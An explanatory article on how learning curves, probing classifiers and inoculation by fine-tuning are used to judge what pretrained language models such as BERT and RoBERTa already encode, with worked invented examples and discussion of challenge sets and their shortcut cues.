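# Learning Curves as Evidence of What Pretrained Language Models Already Encode

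## What question is a learning curve meant to answer?

A learning curve plots a system's performance on a task against the number of examples it has trained on. Researchers use these curves to find out where a language model's abilities came from. A language model first trains at length on ordinary text, and often trains briefly afterwards on labelled examples of one task. If the model then does the task well, either stage may have supplied the ability, and the final score can be the same in both cases. The number of examples needed in the second stage is a clue to which stage supplied it.

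### Pretraining, representations and heads

In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives text that has missing words or breaks off, and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to predict the words it cannot see. Nobody has to label anything, because the answers come from the text itself. Much of the research on learning curves began with a model called BERT. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) randomly picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The smaller of BERT's two versions has 110 million weights.

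RoBERTa followed BERT a year later with the same architecture. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT had received far too little training. They trained for longer, on more than 160 gigabytes of text instead of BERT's 16, and dropped BERT's second pretraining exercise. Because the two models have nearly the same design but very different pretraining, comparing them helps show what pretraining contributes. Both models matter because researchers worked out the method on them, but they are small and old by the standards of 2026, and results on them are no guide to what current models can do.

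BERT computes a list of numbers for every token at each layer, 768 of them in the smaller version. The list depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. This list, or vector, is called a *representation*, and the final layers that turn it into an answer are called the *head*. During pretraining, the head turns the vector at a hidden position into a probability for each of 30,000 tokens. For a new task, such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, Devlin and colleagues replace it with a much smaller head. The new head has one weight per number in the vector for each possible label, so two labels require 1,536 new weights.

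In *full fine-tuning*, training on the task can change all the weights, both the 110 million pretrained ones and the 1,536 new ones. With a *frozen model*, the pretrained weights stay fixed and only a classifier on top of them is trained. Researchers call that classifier a *probe* when they use it to find out what the representations contain. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to train a classifier to predict some property, such as each word's part of speech, from one layer's vectors and then measure its accuracy.

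### The problem of attribution

Suppose a probe for parts of speech scores 97%. The probe may have learned the task itself from its training labels, so the score alone is not enough to conclude that the vectors contain parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how serious this worry is. They worked with ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. Alongside the real task, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No fact about language helps predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A linear probe, which scores each tag by a weighted sum of the numbers in the word's vector, reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one extra layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's 97.3% is weak evidence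 about ELMo, because it does almost as well on tags that mean nothing.

A high score from a frozen model can mislead in the same way when the classifier on top is large. Devlin and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on finding names in text. Full fine-tuning of the smaller BERT scored 96.4 on F1, a measure that combines the share of names the system finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The frozen model scored 96.1. The frozen vectors may already have held almost everything the task needed, but the frozen model also had a two-layer recurrent network on top, which reads the vectors in sequence and can learn a great deal from a full training set. The two scores alone don't show how much each part contributed.

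Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, called this attribution of performance a fundamental challenge and used learning curves as part of their answer. Inoculation by fine-tuning (2019), another early use of the idea, further trains an already trained model on a small number of examples that it gets wrong, to see how it adapts. It is unrelated to "inoculation prompting", a technique in which training prompts ask for an unwanted behaviour so that the model shows less of it later. Two 2025 papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* introduced that technique, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

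*Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) formally defines a point on the curve as a learner's performance averaged over random training sets of one size. The horizontal axis shows that size. Engineers also use the name for a plot of performance against passes through a fixed set of examples, but that plot shows the effect of more training time rather than more information. The left end of the curve is *zero-shot accuracy*, the accuracy before any training on the task. A new head with random weights can only guess, so zero-shot accuracy is informative only if the model already has a head that can answer, as BERT does when the task is to fill in a missing word.

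Hewitt and Liang found that cutting the probe's training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400 helped to separate real parts of speech from random tags. They suggest that this is because the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the arbitrary one. On a second task, which asks for the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same cut also made the probe considerably less accurate on the real version of the task.

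An invented example shows what the extra points on a curve add. A task asks whether the object named in a sentence floats in water. Guessing earns 50%, and the test sentences name objects that appear nowhere in the training examples. Two frozen models, each with the same kind of probe, produce these accuracies:

| Training examples | 0 | 60 | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 68% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
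| Model B (invented) | 50% | 53% | 62% | 79% | 91% |

A researcher who trains on all 4,000 examples and reports one figure will report a tie. One who stops at 60 will see 91% against 53%, and may wrongly conclude that Model B cannot support the task at all. The whole curve shows that the two models end up level, but that Model A's probe became accurate with far fewer examples. Sixty yes-or-no labels carry at most 60 bits of information, none of it directly about the objects in the test. If Model A's probe is right about corks and anvils after 60 examples, the knowledge probably came from somewhere else, and the examples mainly taught the probe what the question was. Four thousand labelled sentences, however, are enough to teach a probe a fair amount about which materials sink.

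### Four things that "encodes" can mean

It is natural to say that Model A "encodes" which objects float. The word is slippery, though. Belinkov found that researchers often write of the quality, readability or usability of a representation without defining these terms precisely. At least four claims can stand behind the word:

- **Presence:** the representation contains information about the property.
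- **Simple extraction:** a simple learner can recover the property from the representation.
- **Few-example extraction:** a learner can recover it after seeing few labelled examples.
- **Use:** the model itself relies on the property when it produces its output.

It is surprisingly easy for a representation to contain information about a linguistic property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, express this information as mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T before one sees the representation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Processing a sentence cannot add information about it, so BERT's vectors hold no more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, the vectors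 also hold no less, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. This argument does not depend on pretraining, so the vectors of a network with random weights would hold just as much information, provided that the network kept sentences distinct.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give the example of an intercepted encrypted message. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plan no matter how much computation it would take to break the cipher, so it can contain information that may be of no use to anyone.

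In practice, experiments measure how much information a probe can extract. In Pimentel and colleagues' Turkish experiment, the probe recovered 0.13 bits *less* about parts of speech from a multilingual BERT than from fixed word vectors that ignore context. The BERT vectors cannot actually contain less of this information, because each one determines which word it stands for. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set, and asked the field to work out what "ease of extraction" means.

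One way to define what a pretrained model already encodes is by what a simple learner, usually a linear probe, can extract from it. But there is no agreed measure of simplicity. Pimentel and colleagues object that counting layers will not provide one, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is large enough.

Few-example extraction measures how many labels a learner needs instead of how complex the learner is. Whitney and colleagues hold that the best representation is the one that allows the most efficient learning of the task, and one of their measures of efficiency is the number of labelled examples needed. Information is *accessible* to a specified learner if that learner can extract it from few examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argue that success with a small probe and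 success with little data both reflect the strength of the regularity that connects the vectors to the labels. Their measurements of the two agreed on part-of-speech tagging. The two can still differ, because a simple rule may take many examples to learn. A linear rule over 768 numbers is simple, but a linear probe of that size can normally fit any labels to 60 vectors, so 60 examples may leave it with many rules that fit and no good way to choose among them.

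To say that a model uses information is a claim about the model, while the other kinds of extraction concern an outside learner. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a probe that detected the starts of phrases in BERT's vectors with 85% accuracy. They then erased that information from the vectors, and BERT predicted words as accurately as before. Newer models also show a gap between what can be extracted and what the model uses. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B a linear method can often recover which category a concept belongs to, but the directions it finds only weakly affect the model's word predictions. Some philosophers would not say that a model "represents" the information in such cases. Harding's criteria, as summarised in *Representation in large language models* (2025), require both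 that a pattern of activity carry information about a property and that the system use this information for the task.

A learning curve bears on few-example extraction. That claim is stronger than presence, which is nearly free, and it leaves use open.

### The inference and its weak premise

Talmor and colleagues write that "A model that adapts from fewer examples arguably has better representations" for the task. The word "arguably" covers a short argument:

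1. If a representation has already done most of the work that a task requires, a learner on top of it needs few examples.
2. This learner needed few examples.
3. So the representation had probably done most of the work.

A counting argument supports the first step. We can treat the learner as choosing among candidate rules that map vectors to answers. A yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of remaining candidates, so identifying one rule among N takes at least log₂ N labels, which is about 10 for a thousand rules and 50 for 2⁵⁰. If a representation makes the property explicit, a suitable learner has few serious candidates and needs only a few labels. The second step is an observation that anyone can check by repeating the experiment.

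But the conclusion does not follow from these two steps alone, since the learner may have needed few examples for some other reason. The argument also needs the premise that *if the representation had not already supplied most of what the task requires, this learner would probably have needed many examples*, and this is the premise that needs defending. Talmor and colleagues assume that a learner with useful representations will need few examples, and one can accept that while doubting its converse.

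A puzzle that Whitney and colleagues use for another purpose shows how the premise can fail. Each input is a string of random bits, say 50 of them, and the label records whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. The "representation" is just the raw string. A learner that assumes a rule of this form can treat the examples as a system of equations and solve for the positions, and 60 examples will suffice more than 999 times in 1,000. With the same 60 examples, a learner that gives each new string the label of the most similar old one would do little better than guessing. The first learner needs so few examples because of what it assumes about the rule. The task itself can also make learning easy, for instance if every floating object in the training and test sentences happens to be "wooden".

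How much a steep curve should move one's opinion therefore depends on a comparison, which Bayes' rule makes explicit:

odds after the result = odds before × P(few examples suffice | work done) / P(few examples suffice | work not done)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the odds are even that the representation already encodes what the task requires, and that if it does, a few examples will suffice 90% of the time. If they would suffice only 10% of the time otherwise, then seeing them suffice raises the odds to nine to one. If the task is so easy that they would suffice 60% of the time anyway, the odds rise only to three to two, even though the curve could be equally steep in both cases.

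Researchers can investigate the denominator by training the same learner on a model that has had no pretraining, or by removing the words that give a question its meaning. Talmor and colleagues did both. In the example of the floating objects, Model B provides a partial check of this kind. It was tested on the same sentences with the same kind of probe and was still near chance after 60 examples, so Model A's success is unlikely to come from an obvious cue in the sentences or an especially capable probe. The difference between the two models' representations is a better explanation.

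Model B's slow curve is harder to interpret. Its vectors may lack the property, or they may encode it in a form that this probe learns slowly. Talmor and colleagues also warn that a model can do badly because a task's wording differs from the model's pretraining text. They expect a few examples to correct for that when the representation is useful. This repeats the first step of the argument, and it holds only if the learner can make that correction.

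## How does inoculation by fine-tuning work?

Inoculation by fine-tuning began with a narrower question than where a model's abilities come from. By 2018 researchers had built a number of *challenge sets*, test data that target a particular weakness of models that do well on a standard benchmark. Models often failed these tests while people passed them. A failure can mean that the model is unable to handle what the test contains, or merely that its training data never included anything like it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell the two apart: give the model a small dose of challenge examples and see how well it adapts. (This is not the Liu who led the work on RoBERTa.)

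Five of the six challenge sets concern natural language inference, or NLI. An NLI system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open, which is labeled "neutral". MultiNLI is a standard collection of such pairs. The word overlap challenge set adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis in ordinary MultiNLI pairs. The addition doesn't change the right answer, but it lowers the accuracy of systems trained on MultiNLI.

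### The procedure

1. Train a model on the original training set, then measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge test set. The difference between the two scores is the *performance gap*.
2. Draw 1,000 random challenge examples and form nested subsets of them, so that the smallest subset lies inside the next, and so on.
3. For each subset, take the model from step 1 and continue its training on that subset alone. Stop when accuracy on a held-out part of the *original* data has not improved for five passes.
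4. Measure the resulting models on both test sets.

This produces two learning curves, which show performance on the challenge task and the original task against the number of challenge examples used for fine-tuning. Because the subsets are nested, each new point adds examples to the earlier ones, which removes some of the noise. Each curve still depends on a single random draw of 1,000 examples. The stopping rule uses data from the original task to avoid using extra challenge labels and to keep the model from completely forgetting that task.

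Liu and colleagues used ESIM and the decomposable attention model for NLI, and BiDAF and QANet for reading comprehension. None of these was BERT; all four are neural networks designed for one kind of task. The paper uses "pre-trained" to mean already trained on that task, not on raw text. Fine-tuning continued the training of the network itself, rather than freezing it and training a probe on top. Because the model keeps its existing head, its zero-shot accuracy on the challenge set is meaningful.

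### Three outcomes

Liu and colleagues distinguish three results and attach a reading to each:

| After inoculation | Proposed reading | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge accuracy rises to about the original level, and original accuracy holds | The original training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither accuracy moves | The model has a weakness that a little exposure does not cure | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
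| Original accuracy falls, whatever happens to challenge accuracy | The two datasets conflict, for example in their label proportions or in accidental cues | Numerical reasoning, Adversarial SQuAD |

Results can also fall between these cases, and then the method gives no verdict without further analysis.

Fine-tuning on 100 examples was enough for ESIM to close more than 90% of the gap on the word overlap set and on a negation set that adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, while keeping its accuracy on MultiNLI. That is less than 0.03% of the number of examples in its original training. It is unusually safe to infer here that the model already had the ability before fine-tuning, because each challenge item is a normal NLI pair plus a few empty words, and the model's ordinary test score already shows how well it handles such pairs without them. The 100 examples only had to teach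 it to ignore those words.

On spelling errors, by contrast, neither NLI model closed much of the gap, and neither lost accuracy on the original task. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weakness goes beyond the representation of words, because a version of ESIM that also reads each word letter by letter showed much the same flat curve. They tested this version because the vocabulary might have been the cause, since a network that looks up whole words has nothing useful stored for "ordets" in place of "orders". Accuracy also barely changed on the length mismatch set, which adds "and true is true" to the premise five times, though ESIM had only 2.5 points to recover there.

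The paper calls this outcome a "fundamental weakness of the model", but the flat curve is equally consistent with a model that learns to cope with misspellings slowly. The largest dose was 1,000 examples, and the model might still learn the skill from 50,000.

The remaining challenge set, Adversarial SQuAD, tests reading comprehension. Each question comes with a passage that contains the answer and ends with an extra sentence that resembles the question but answers a different one. After fine-tuning on 400 examples, BiDAF had closed more than 60% of the gap, but its performance on the original test had dropped by about 7%. The paper suggests that the model may have learned where the misleading sentence always appears. A network can do well on this set by ignoring the last sentence, without getting any better at reading comprehension.

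Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested that suspicion on ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained language model. They made a copy of the challenge set with the sentences of each passage shuffled. Inoculation with 700 random examples raised the F1 score, which here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, from 71.0 to 81.3 on the ordinary challenge set but only from 69.1 to 73.9 on the shuffled copy. About half the gain therefore depended on the order of the sentences. The paper describes no held-out part of the challenge set, so memorization of the training examples may have inflated both gains.

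### How three rules pass a test of arithmetic

In one item from the numerical reasoning set, the premise is that Tim has 350 pounds of cement in bags of three sizes, and the hypothesis is that he has less than 750 pounds. The set's creators had concluded that NLI models could not reason about numbers or quantifiers. But ESIM closed the entire gap after only 100 examples, and the decomposable attention model did so after 750, though both lost a good deal of accuracy on MultiNLI.

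Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that a network had picked up arithmetic from so few sentence pairs, and went looking for something easier that it could have learned. They found that three rules, which apply in order and never look at a number, classify 82% of the set correctly:

| Rule | Examples covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than": answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
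| The hypothesis contains one of these phrases: answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Only the premise contains one: answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| All three together | 7,596 | 6,233 |

Guessing would score 33%, because the set has equal numbers of each label. The rules may also explain why MultiNLI accuracy fell. Most ordinary sentence pairs contain neither phrase, so a model that learned the first rule and applied it outside the challenge set would label nearly all of them contradictions.

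A steep curve on this set is very weak evidence of numerical ability, whether gained before inoculation or during it, because even a model that knew nothing about quantities would probably have needed only a few examples. The warning sign was the drop in performance on the original task. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that when models learn a challenge set quickly but get worse at the original task, the set probably covers only a narrow part of the phenomenon it is named after. They also warn about lopsided labels. In the antonym challenge set from the same collection, every answer is "contradiction", so a model can "adapt" by always giving that answer.

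However, original accuracy can also fall because of the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the weights. For each dose, Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the challenge accuracy of the one that did best on the challenge set, regardless of its effect on the original task. A high learning rate may overwrite old skills when the model could have learned the new task nearly as well with a lower one.

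### Lossless inoculation

*Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019) changed the selection rule to deal with this and added BERT to the experiments. Its challenge sets are *semantic fragments*, small artificial portions of English that a program generates from logical templates. Six cover elementary logic: negation, "and" and "or", quantifiers, counting, conditionals and comparatives. For example, the premise that Dave has only visited Israel entails that Dave didn't visit Russia, but leaves open whether Bill visited Israel. Two more, one simple and one hard, cover monotonicity, the reasoning by which "all dogs danced" entails "all poodles danced" but not "all mammals danced".

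For each number k of fragment examples, from 50 to 3,000, they fine-tuned J versions of a model with different settings, mainly different learning rates and training lengths. From these versions M₁, …, M_J they kept the one with the best average score:

M*(k) = argmax over M in {M₁, …, M_J} of ½ [S_frag(M) + S_orig(M)]

Here S_frag is accuracy on the fragment and S_orig is accuracy on the original benchmark. Suppose one setting gives 99% on the fragment and 70% on the benchmark, and another gives 96% and 83%. The averages are 84.5 and 89.5, so this rule selects the second setting, although the earlier rule would have selected the first. Richardson and colleagues call this *lossless inoculation*, but the formula doesn't guarantee zero loss, because a large enough gain on the fragment can outweigh a drop on the benchmark. Computing S_frag also takes labelled fragment examples beyond the k used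 for training, so each point requires more labels than the horizontal axis shows.

Before inoculation, a BERT model that had trained on MultiNLI and a similar collection called SNLI averaged 47.3% on the six logic fragments. A simple network that trained on the fragments but saw only the hypotheses did slightly better, at 49.3%. After inoculation the results were:

| Model | Logic fragments | Monotonicity fragments | Change on MultiNLI |
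|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0% | 97.8% | −1.3 points |
| ESIM | 86.4% | 96.5% | −5.9 points |
| Decomposable attention | 71.7% | 93.5% | −6.7 points |

A final score of 98% does not show that BERT already encoded the logic before inoculation, because a model that starts with no competence in inference can score about as high. Richardson and colleagues also trained models on each fragment from scratch, meaning with no earlier NLI training, and in nearly all cases the models mastered it. Counting was the hardest. The fragments can therefore be learned from the few thousand examples provided.

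The models trained from scratch then scored below chance on the ordinary benchmarks, and even on a hand-written diagnostic test of many of the same logical phenomena. What they had learned worked on the templates but did not carry over to normal sentences. This makes it unclear what BERT learned from the same templates. There is some evidence in BERT's favour, since the people and places in the logic test sentences never appeared in training, and BERT also held up on a monotonicity test with new nouns and verbs.

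An argument for prior knowledge would have to rest on the gap between the curves, which is how many fewer examples the NLI-trained model needs than the one trained "from scratch". For BERT, even this comparison would be limited, because the "from scratch" model keeps its text pretraining. The gap would therefore show what NLI training contributed, not what BERT had learned from Wikipedia and books.

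The small loss on MultiNLI doesn't settle whether BERT already encoded the fragment either. Richardson and colleagues themselves read it as a sign that one can *teach* BERT a new fragment quickly without much damage. A network of BERT's size may have ample capacity to learn something new without changing its old behaviour.

### From challenge sets to prior competence

Later in 2019 the method became an explicit test of what a model knows. Richardson and Sabharwal (2019), in *What Does My QA Model Know?*, took models that had trained on school science questions and asked whether they had the basic knowledge that such questions require. Their assumption is that if a model keeps its performance on the original task, the speed with which it learns a new one "provides evidence of prior competence". To check the condition they define the *inoculation cost*:

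inoculation cost = S_orig before inoculation − S_orig after inoculation

They generated multiple-choice questions with five options from a dictionary and from WordNet, a database that links English words to definitions, synonyms and broader or narrower concepts. In one set, the answer is a *hyponym*, or narrower concept, such as "poodle" for a kind of dog. "Poodle" is one link, or hop, from "dog" in the database and two from "canine". Other sets cover definitions, synonyms, broader concepts (hypernyms) and the sense of an ambiguous word. The main models were the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa. After general pretraining, both had trained on about 35,000 science questions, and RoBERTa had also trained on a reading comprehension dataset.

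On two-hop hyponym questions with randomly chosen wrong options, RoBERTa scored 59% before inoculation and 77% after 100 examples. Richardson and Sabharwal call this strong evidence of prior competence. A hundred five-way answers carry at most about 232 bits of information, and WordNet has around 117,000 concepts, so the model cannot have learned much of the taxonomy from the examples, though it could have learned how the questions work. The templates are stilted, and a model that encodes the fact that a poodle is a canine may still answer incorrectly because of the wording. Richardson and Sabharwal therefore treat zero-shot accuracy as a lower bound on competence.

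They could also have taught it a trick, as in the numerical reasoning set. To look for tricks, Richardson and Sabharwal trained *answer-only* models, which see the five options but never the question. Any score well above 20% then points to a giveaway in the options themselves. These are the results on the test questions:

| Accuracy on test questions | Definitions | Synonyms | Hypernyms | Hyponyms | Word sense |
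|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only RoBERTa, 3,000 examples | 28.6% | 40.1% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 31.7% |
| RoBERTa science model, zero-shot | 77.1% | 64.2% | 71.0% | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| The same after up to 3,000 examples | 89.3% | 81.3% | 87.7% | 89.4% | 85.9% |
| Inoculation cost, in points | 1.33 | 1.31 | 0.74 | 1.64 | 2.23 |
| Human estimate | 91.2% | 87.4% | 96% | 95.5% | 95.6% |

The check showed that an answer-only model could reach 56% on an early version of the word-sense questions, partly because of where the wrong options came from, and the researchers removed those options. The hypernym questions had a giveaway that survived several attempts at filtering and that the researchers never identified, so the jump from 71.0% to 87.7% on hypernyms is poor evidence of knowledge. The 71.0% is safer evidence, since RoBERTa had not yet seen any examples from which to learn the giveaway. The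 options in the definition questions contain few clues to the answer, and zero-shot accuracy was already 77.1%.

Hyponyms are a harder case because it is unclear whether BERT already knew the taxonomy or learned it from the examples. BERT scored 27.0% zero-shot, not far above chance, and 88.0% after inoculation with up to 3,000 examples. A network with ready-made word vectors but no language-model pretraining reached 64.2% when trained directly on the hyponym questions. BERT's further 24 points probably owe something to its pretraining, but a learner that starts with much less can reach the first 64. RoBERTa's result after a hundred examples also looks more impressive next to this network, which needed up to 3,000 to reach 64%, although that figure covers all the hyponym questions and not just the easier ones with random wrong options.

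The inoculation cost is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because a low cost is compatible with both existing competence and new learning. Richardson and Sabharwal interpret it both ways. In one passage, they treat fast learning with stable original scores as evidence of high competence. In another, they say a low cost shows the capacity of these models "to absorb new phenomena", though the test was supposed to rule out new learning. They also use the selection formula of lossless inoculation, so each reported cost belongs to a version of the model that they chose partly because its cost was low. A high cost is informative. ESIM lost between 5 and 7 points on these sets, so it clearly had to change a great deal.

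Accuracy on single questions can hide patchy knowledge, so the paper also groups the questions about each concept into clusters and counts a cluster as correct only if the model answers every question in it correctly. After inoculation, RoBERTa got 75.0% of definition clusters, 61.7% of synonym clusters, 54.0% of hypernym clusters and 36.7% of hyponym clusters entirely right. It answered 81.2% of the single hyponym questions correctly, and a hyponym cluster has about 11 questions on average. If errors fell independently, RoBERTa would get all 11 right only about one time in ten. The higher actual rate shows that the errors bunch together, and RoBERTa seems to know some concepts well and have trouble with others. This is roughly what we would expect if the knowledge came from uneven exposure to words in earlier training, though a partly successful trick could also produce bunching.

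The design cannot show whether competence that predates inoculation came from pretraining on text or from training on the science questions. Richardson and Sabharwal say that either would count for their purposes. They also acknowledge that behavioural tests have difficulty distinguishing knowledge gained in pretraining from knowledge gained in fine-tuning, and they recommend treating the positive results with caution.

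### Later uses

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, applied the original procedure to NLI with tables. The premise is a Wikipedia infobox, such as the one for the album *Breakfast in America*, and the model is the larger RoBERTa. One challenge set makes small edits to the hypotheses, often to flip the correct label. Another changes facts in the table to test whether the model relies on the table or on what it has memorized. The researchers inoculated the model with nested sets of 100, 200 and 300 examples.

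Fine-tuning on 100 edited hypotheses raised accuracy on the flipped items from 51.5% to 57.9%, and the next 200 brought no further gain. Accuracy on the main test set fell from 74.9% to 67.4%. With altered tables, accuracy on the flipped items rose from 44.0% to 52.1% after 300 examples, and accuracy on the main test set again fell to about 67%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that inoculation harms performance on the original task in both cases, and suspect that RoBERTa had been relying on accidental cues that no longer hold in the challenge sets.

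For the edited hypotheses, the paper's own results suggest a simpler explanation. The challenge examples include no neutral pairs, because neutral items were hard to edit reliably. On original test items without neutral pairs, accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%, so most of the seven-point loss must have come from neutral pairs, presumably because the model had learned to give that answer less often. The first inoculation paper warned of this problem with unbalanced labels. This imbalance does not explain the loss for the altered tables, where accuracy fell by about six points even with the neutral pairs left out.

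Work from 2026 mostly uses the inoculation procedure without trying to find out what the model knew beforehand. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, cite inoculation as a model for their defence, which retrains a sentiment classifier on phrases generated to fool it. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports the familiar trade-off that fine-tuning models that write code on altered inputs makes them more robust but slightly lowers their performance on clean ones.

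The trade-off depends heavily on how the model is trained. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), higher learning rates could improve Llama-3.1-8B's gains on a new task but caused substantial losses on earlier ones. The experimenters chose the batch size at each learning rate using a joint measure of new and old performance, much as lossless inoculation does. An inoculation cost therefore depends on both the model and the training recipe, and two models' costs are comparable only if their training settings were searched equally carefully.

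Researchers have also inferred prior knowledge from quick learning in much larger models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples brought a model level with OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning, and argues that the most natural explanation is that the ability was already present in the pretrained weights. It does seem unlikely that 1,000 examples could teach an untrained network to reason. But pretraining could have left the model either able to reason or able to *learn* to reason from few examples, and the result is consistent with both.

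*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) comes closer to testing the assumption directly, because it measures prior knowledge first and learning speed afterwards. Each fact pairs a medical term with its catalogue code. For some pairs, the pretrained model showed traces of the right code but didn't reliably produce it. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on these to 100%, against 60% on the others. Accuracy on the first group stopped improving by the tenth pass through the data, while accuracy on the others kept improving up to the twentieth. Prior knowledge was therefore associated with faster learning, but the model also learned most of the facts of which it had shown no trace. The study also tracked learning over repeated exposure to the same facts rather than over a growing number of examples.

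## What do learning curves on frozen BERT and RoBERTa show?

Inoculation retrains the network itself, so a model that adapts quickly may have learned something new. In oLMpics, Talmor and colleagues reduced that risk by freezing BERT and RoBERTa and training only the head. They also chose tasks that a language model can attempt without task training, so that zero-shot accuracy would be meaningful. oLMpics has eight tests of simple reasoning, such as comparing two people's ages or the sizes of two objects, and six follow this design. The other two need longer answers, so the researchers fine-tuned the whole network for those. The results date from 2019 and 2020.

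### Filling in a blank

Each item is a sentence with one word missing and a short list of candidates. In the age task, the sentence opens with "A 21 year old person is ___ than me in age" and closes with "If I am a 35 year old person", and the candidates are "younger" and "older". The frozen model computes a vector h for the blank, which has 1,024 numbers in the larger models. The head then turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, but only the candidates' scores count:

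l = head(h)

p = softmax(l + m)

The list m holds 0 for each candidate and −∞ for every other token. Softmax turns the candidates' scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the most probable candidate is the model's answer. Because pretraining consisted largely of filling in blanks, the head can answer without further training.

High zero-shot accuracy is the clearest evidence this design can produce that a model already encodes what a task requires, since there are no training examples that could have taught the task. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because the wording of the task may have caused it. Talmor and colleagues reduced this problem by trying several phrasings of each task and keeping the one with the best average zero-shot accuracy across all the models, but the chosen wording may still suit some models better than others.

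They then trained the head on 62, 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, repeated the training with different random seeds, and averaged the results. This training doesn't change a sentence's vector h, so the head can only learn to use h differently.

### MAX and WS

Two numbers summarise each curve. MAX is the highest accuracy anywhere on it. WS is a weighted average that gives more weight to the small training sets, and Talmor and colleagues list the weights in a footnote. If a(N) is the accuracy after training on N examples, then

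WS = 0.23·a(62) + 0.20·a(125) + 0.17·a(250) + 0.14·a(500) + 0.11·a(1,000) + 0.08·a(2,000) + 0.07·a(4,000)

The weights add up to 1, and the three smallest training sets have 60% of the total. Zero-shot accuracy has no weight. Here is the calculation for an invented curve:

| Examples | 62 | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented) | 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% | 88% | 94% | 96% | |
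| Weight | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Product | 13.80 | 13.00 | 12.24 | 11.20 | 9.68 | 7.52 | 6.72 | 74.16 |

This curve has a MAX of 96 and a WS of about 74. The plain average would be about 79, so the weighting lowers the score by about five points because the model starts slowly.

WS is related to the area under the curve and to online codelength, a measure in bits that also rewards early success. WS doesn't separate how high a curve is from how fast it rises, so a model that scored 74% at every training size would have almost the same WS as the one in the table, despite having learned nothing from the examples. WS therefore needs to be read together with MAX and zero-shot accuracy. It also depends on the number of candidates, because guessing gives a WS of 50 with two candidates and 20 with five.

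### The controls

The head has a hidden layer, so a curve might rise more because of the head and the examples than because of the frozen vectors. Talmor and colleagues added several controls to test this.

One control removes nearly all the language. The age sentence becomes something like "24 ___ 55", and the answer words "older" and "younger" become "blah" and "ya". The pretrained head should not already associate "blah" with a larger number, so it has to learn the association from the examples. If the learning curve looks much the same, the model was probably not relying on its understanding of the sentence. The researchers measure the difference between the curves by averaging the accuracy lost at each training size, using the same weights as in WS and counting any gain as zero.

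They attribute a model's performance without language mostly to the training of the head. But the model still processes the tokens "24" and "55", which it learned to do in pretraining. If the vector at the blank already reflects which number is larger, quick learning on bare numbers also comes partly from pretraining. The control can show that a model uses the sentence, but not that its remaining performance without the sentence comes entirely from training the head.

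A milder control replaces only a few key words in the sentence with nonsense. In the age task, "than" and "age" might become "blah" and "da". If performance does not change, the model was not using those words. A large drop is evidence that it was, but it may also show that the model is somewhat fragile, since the altered sentence still contains "year old person" twice and a human reader could probably guess the question.

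The baseline without a pretrained language model helps check whether the task is simply easy to learn. It represents each of the first 20 tokens by 50 numbers from GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. The resulting 1,000 numbers go into a head of the same type, which starts with random weights. If the baseline's curve is as good as the language model's, there is little reason to credit the language model's pretraining. GloVe vectors are derived from large amounts of text, so the baseline starts with some information about words, but it has had no training on how words combine.

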